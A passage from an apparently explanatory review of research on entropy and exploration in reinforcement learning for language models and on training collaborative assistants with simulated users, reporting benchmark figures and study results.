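| No bonus | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Plain bonus | 49.2 | 44.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 48.2 | 43.0 |
| KL-Cov | 49.5 | 44.5 |
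| Bonus on selected tokens | 54.6 | 46.1 |

The paper's own method leads, but two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. Five of those 60 problems account for more than half of the method's lead over the plain bonus in the middle column.

Another option is a penalty for departing from the starting model, similar to the one for departing from human play. In tests by Cui and colleagues, this penalty kept entropy stable but made accuracy worse. It worked better in *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries. Without the penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy then stopped improving. With a small early penalty that later shrank, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept rising. A temporary penalty may preserve exploration without holding the model back later, although the two projects also used different models and tasks.

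Some entropy collapses may come from numerical errors. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent whose entropy collapsed when it was trained with DAPO to operate apps. After the researchers corrected problems with numerical precision, its entropy rose rapidly instead.

Keeping entropy high is not enough for good training either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Clip-Cov over a plain entropy bonus or looser clipping. But it reports that entropy stayed high in some runs without Clip-Cov while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell, and that answers later became very short in some runs with Clip-Cov.

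Nearly all these experiments measure whether a model can solve a problem alone, such as a mathematics problem. They provide evidence about exploration, but they don't test whether a model misreads a partner's habits.

### Random words and different moves

Token entropy is also a poor measure of the variety that matters to a partner. If an assistant always responds to a vague request with the same clarifying question, in any of 1,000 equally likely wordings, its entropy over 30 tokens averages 0.23 nats per token. If another assistant asks the question half the time and starts work the other half, always using the same words for each, its entropy over 30 tokens averages only 0.023 nats per token, even though it is the only one of the two whose actions vary.

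For the person, the 1,000 wordings are like the slightly different steps a cook might take to the same pot. Choosing between asking and starting work is more like choosing which pot to fill, because both choices change what the partner has to do next.

Variety in tokens and variety in plans are connected, because a single token can commit a model to a plan. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds higher entropy at words that direct an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however". An entropy bonus at these words might produce different plans, or only different connecting words. To find out, researchers have to group responses by what they do and measure entropy over the groups.

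*ENVS* (2026) does something similar for agents that operate a computer. It samples eight actions from a policy in each of 54 situations and counts actions as the same if they have the same type and target about the same place on the screen. By this measure, agents trained on the results of a branching search chose more varied actions than the starting model, and agents trained with a method called ARPO chose less varied ones.

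Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, also works with whole strategies instead of tokens. Suppose algebra solves 70 per cent of a set of problems and drawing a diagram solves only the remaining 30 per cent. A model that picks each strategy half the time solves 50 per cent of the problems on one try and 99.9 per cent within ten tries. If training makes it choose algebra 90 per cent of the time, it solves 66 per cent on one try but only 90 per cent within ten.

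Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any training that raises the average success rate on a single attempt must lower the success rate on at least one problem. This trade-off would disappear if one strategy worked on every problem. Liu also derives the curve found by Cui and colleagues as a special case, so a model could lose variety in its strategies and still follow the same curve.

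### Practice with simulated users

People often leave out part of what they want when they first ask for help. Training usually rewards a model for its next reply, which encourages it to guess what is missing and answer at once. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, judged each reply by the conversation it led to:

1. Give another language model, GPT-4o-mini, a goal and have it play the user.
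2. For a possible reply, simulate the next few turns of the conversation.
3. Score the conversation for success at the task and for how well the assistant engaged the user, with a deduction for length.
4. Train the assistant to prefer replies that lead to higher scores.

A clarifying question may bring no immediate reward, but it scores well if the simulated user's answer leads to a better result. The training changed the assistant's behaviour, not just its wording. On a separate set of questions, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. It also asked more often when the question was already clear, 28 per cent of the time compared with 10 per cent.

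Wu and colleagues then had 201 people each write a document with an assistant over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time. CollabLLM users also finished faster than people using the original model with an instruction to ask questions. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

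The study shows that practice with a simulated user can produce an assistant people like, but it does not show which part of the training was responsible. Wu and colleagues compared training on simulated conversations with training on rewards for single replies, but only in automated tests, where the simulated conversations gave better results. They did not vary the range of simulated users or the entropy of the assistant's policy.

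### More varied users or more realistic ones?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, changed only the simulated user. They trained copies of the same small model with the same algorithm and the same judges, using four simulators built from one larger model:

- a model told to play a user with a given goal
- a role-playing model that starts from a real user's opening message
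- a role-playing model that also receives a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user
- a model fine-tuned on messages that real users had sent to chatbots

The researchers tested the assistants on 1,024 real conversations, using language models to check each reply against a list of requirements. The original assistant met 51.1 per cent of the requirements. The assistants trained with the four simulators, in the order above, met 53.6, 56.6, 57.7 and 61.5 per cent. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with real opening messages only 51.0 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Personas are the closest thing here to a wider range of partners, and there is little sign that they helped.

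In the study with people, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns. At each turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one. The conversation then continued from that reply.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play over original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator over original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
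| Fine-tuned simulator over basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Data from real users clearly helped, but as with the cloned human in Overcooked, it is uncertain why. The fine-tuned simulator resembles people more closely, and Suh and colleagues suggest it also exposes the assistant to a broader range of behaviour. They describe role-playing models as predictable and cooperative, while real users skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. Testing a simulator that is equally varied but less realistic would help to separate the effects of realism and variety. The persona simulator comes closest, but no participant used the assistant trained with it, and a persona may change a simulated user's tone more than its requests.

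The failure of basic role-play also seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which used a role-playing user successfully. The two studies used different assistants, simulators and scoring rules, so role-play may work under some conditions. Participants in the newer study steered every conversation towards replies they liked, so neither assistant's mistakes affected the conversation for long.

*PersonaForge* (2026) varies simulated users along four dimensions and matches their behaviour to statistics from real users. Training on its conversations raised one model's overall score by 4.1 per cent and another's by 15.7 per cent. But the researchers used the same framework to build the benchmark and the training data, so the gains may partly come from training on simulated users similar to those in the benchmark.

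No published experiment appears to vary policy entropy and the range of simulated users separately and then measure how well people work with the resulting assistants. Such an experiment would need at least four assistants, one for each combination of low or high entropy and a narrow or wide range of users. It would also have to measure variety in conversational moves, because changing token entropy might alter only the wording.

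The results from Overcooked and Hanabi cannot replace this experiment, because agents in those games usually begin with no knowledge of people, whereas a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This prior learning could make varied partners less necessary, or it could leave the model with habits that only varied partners would expose.
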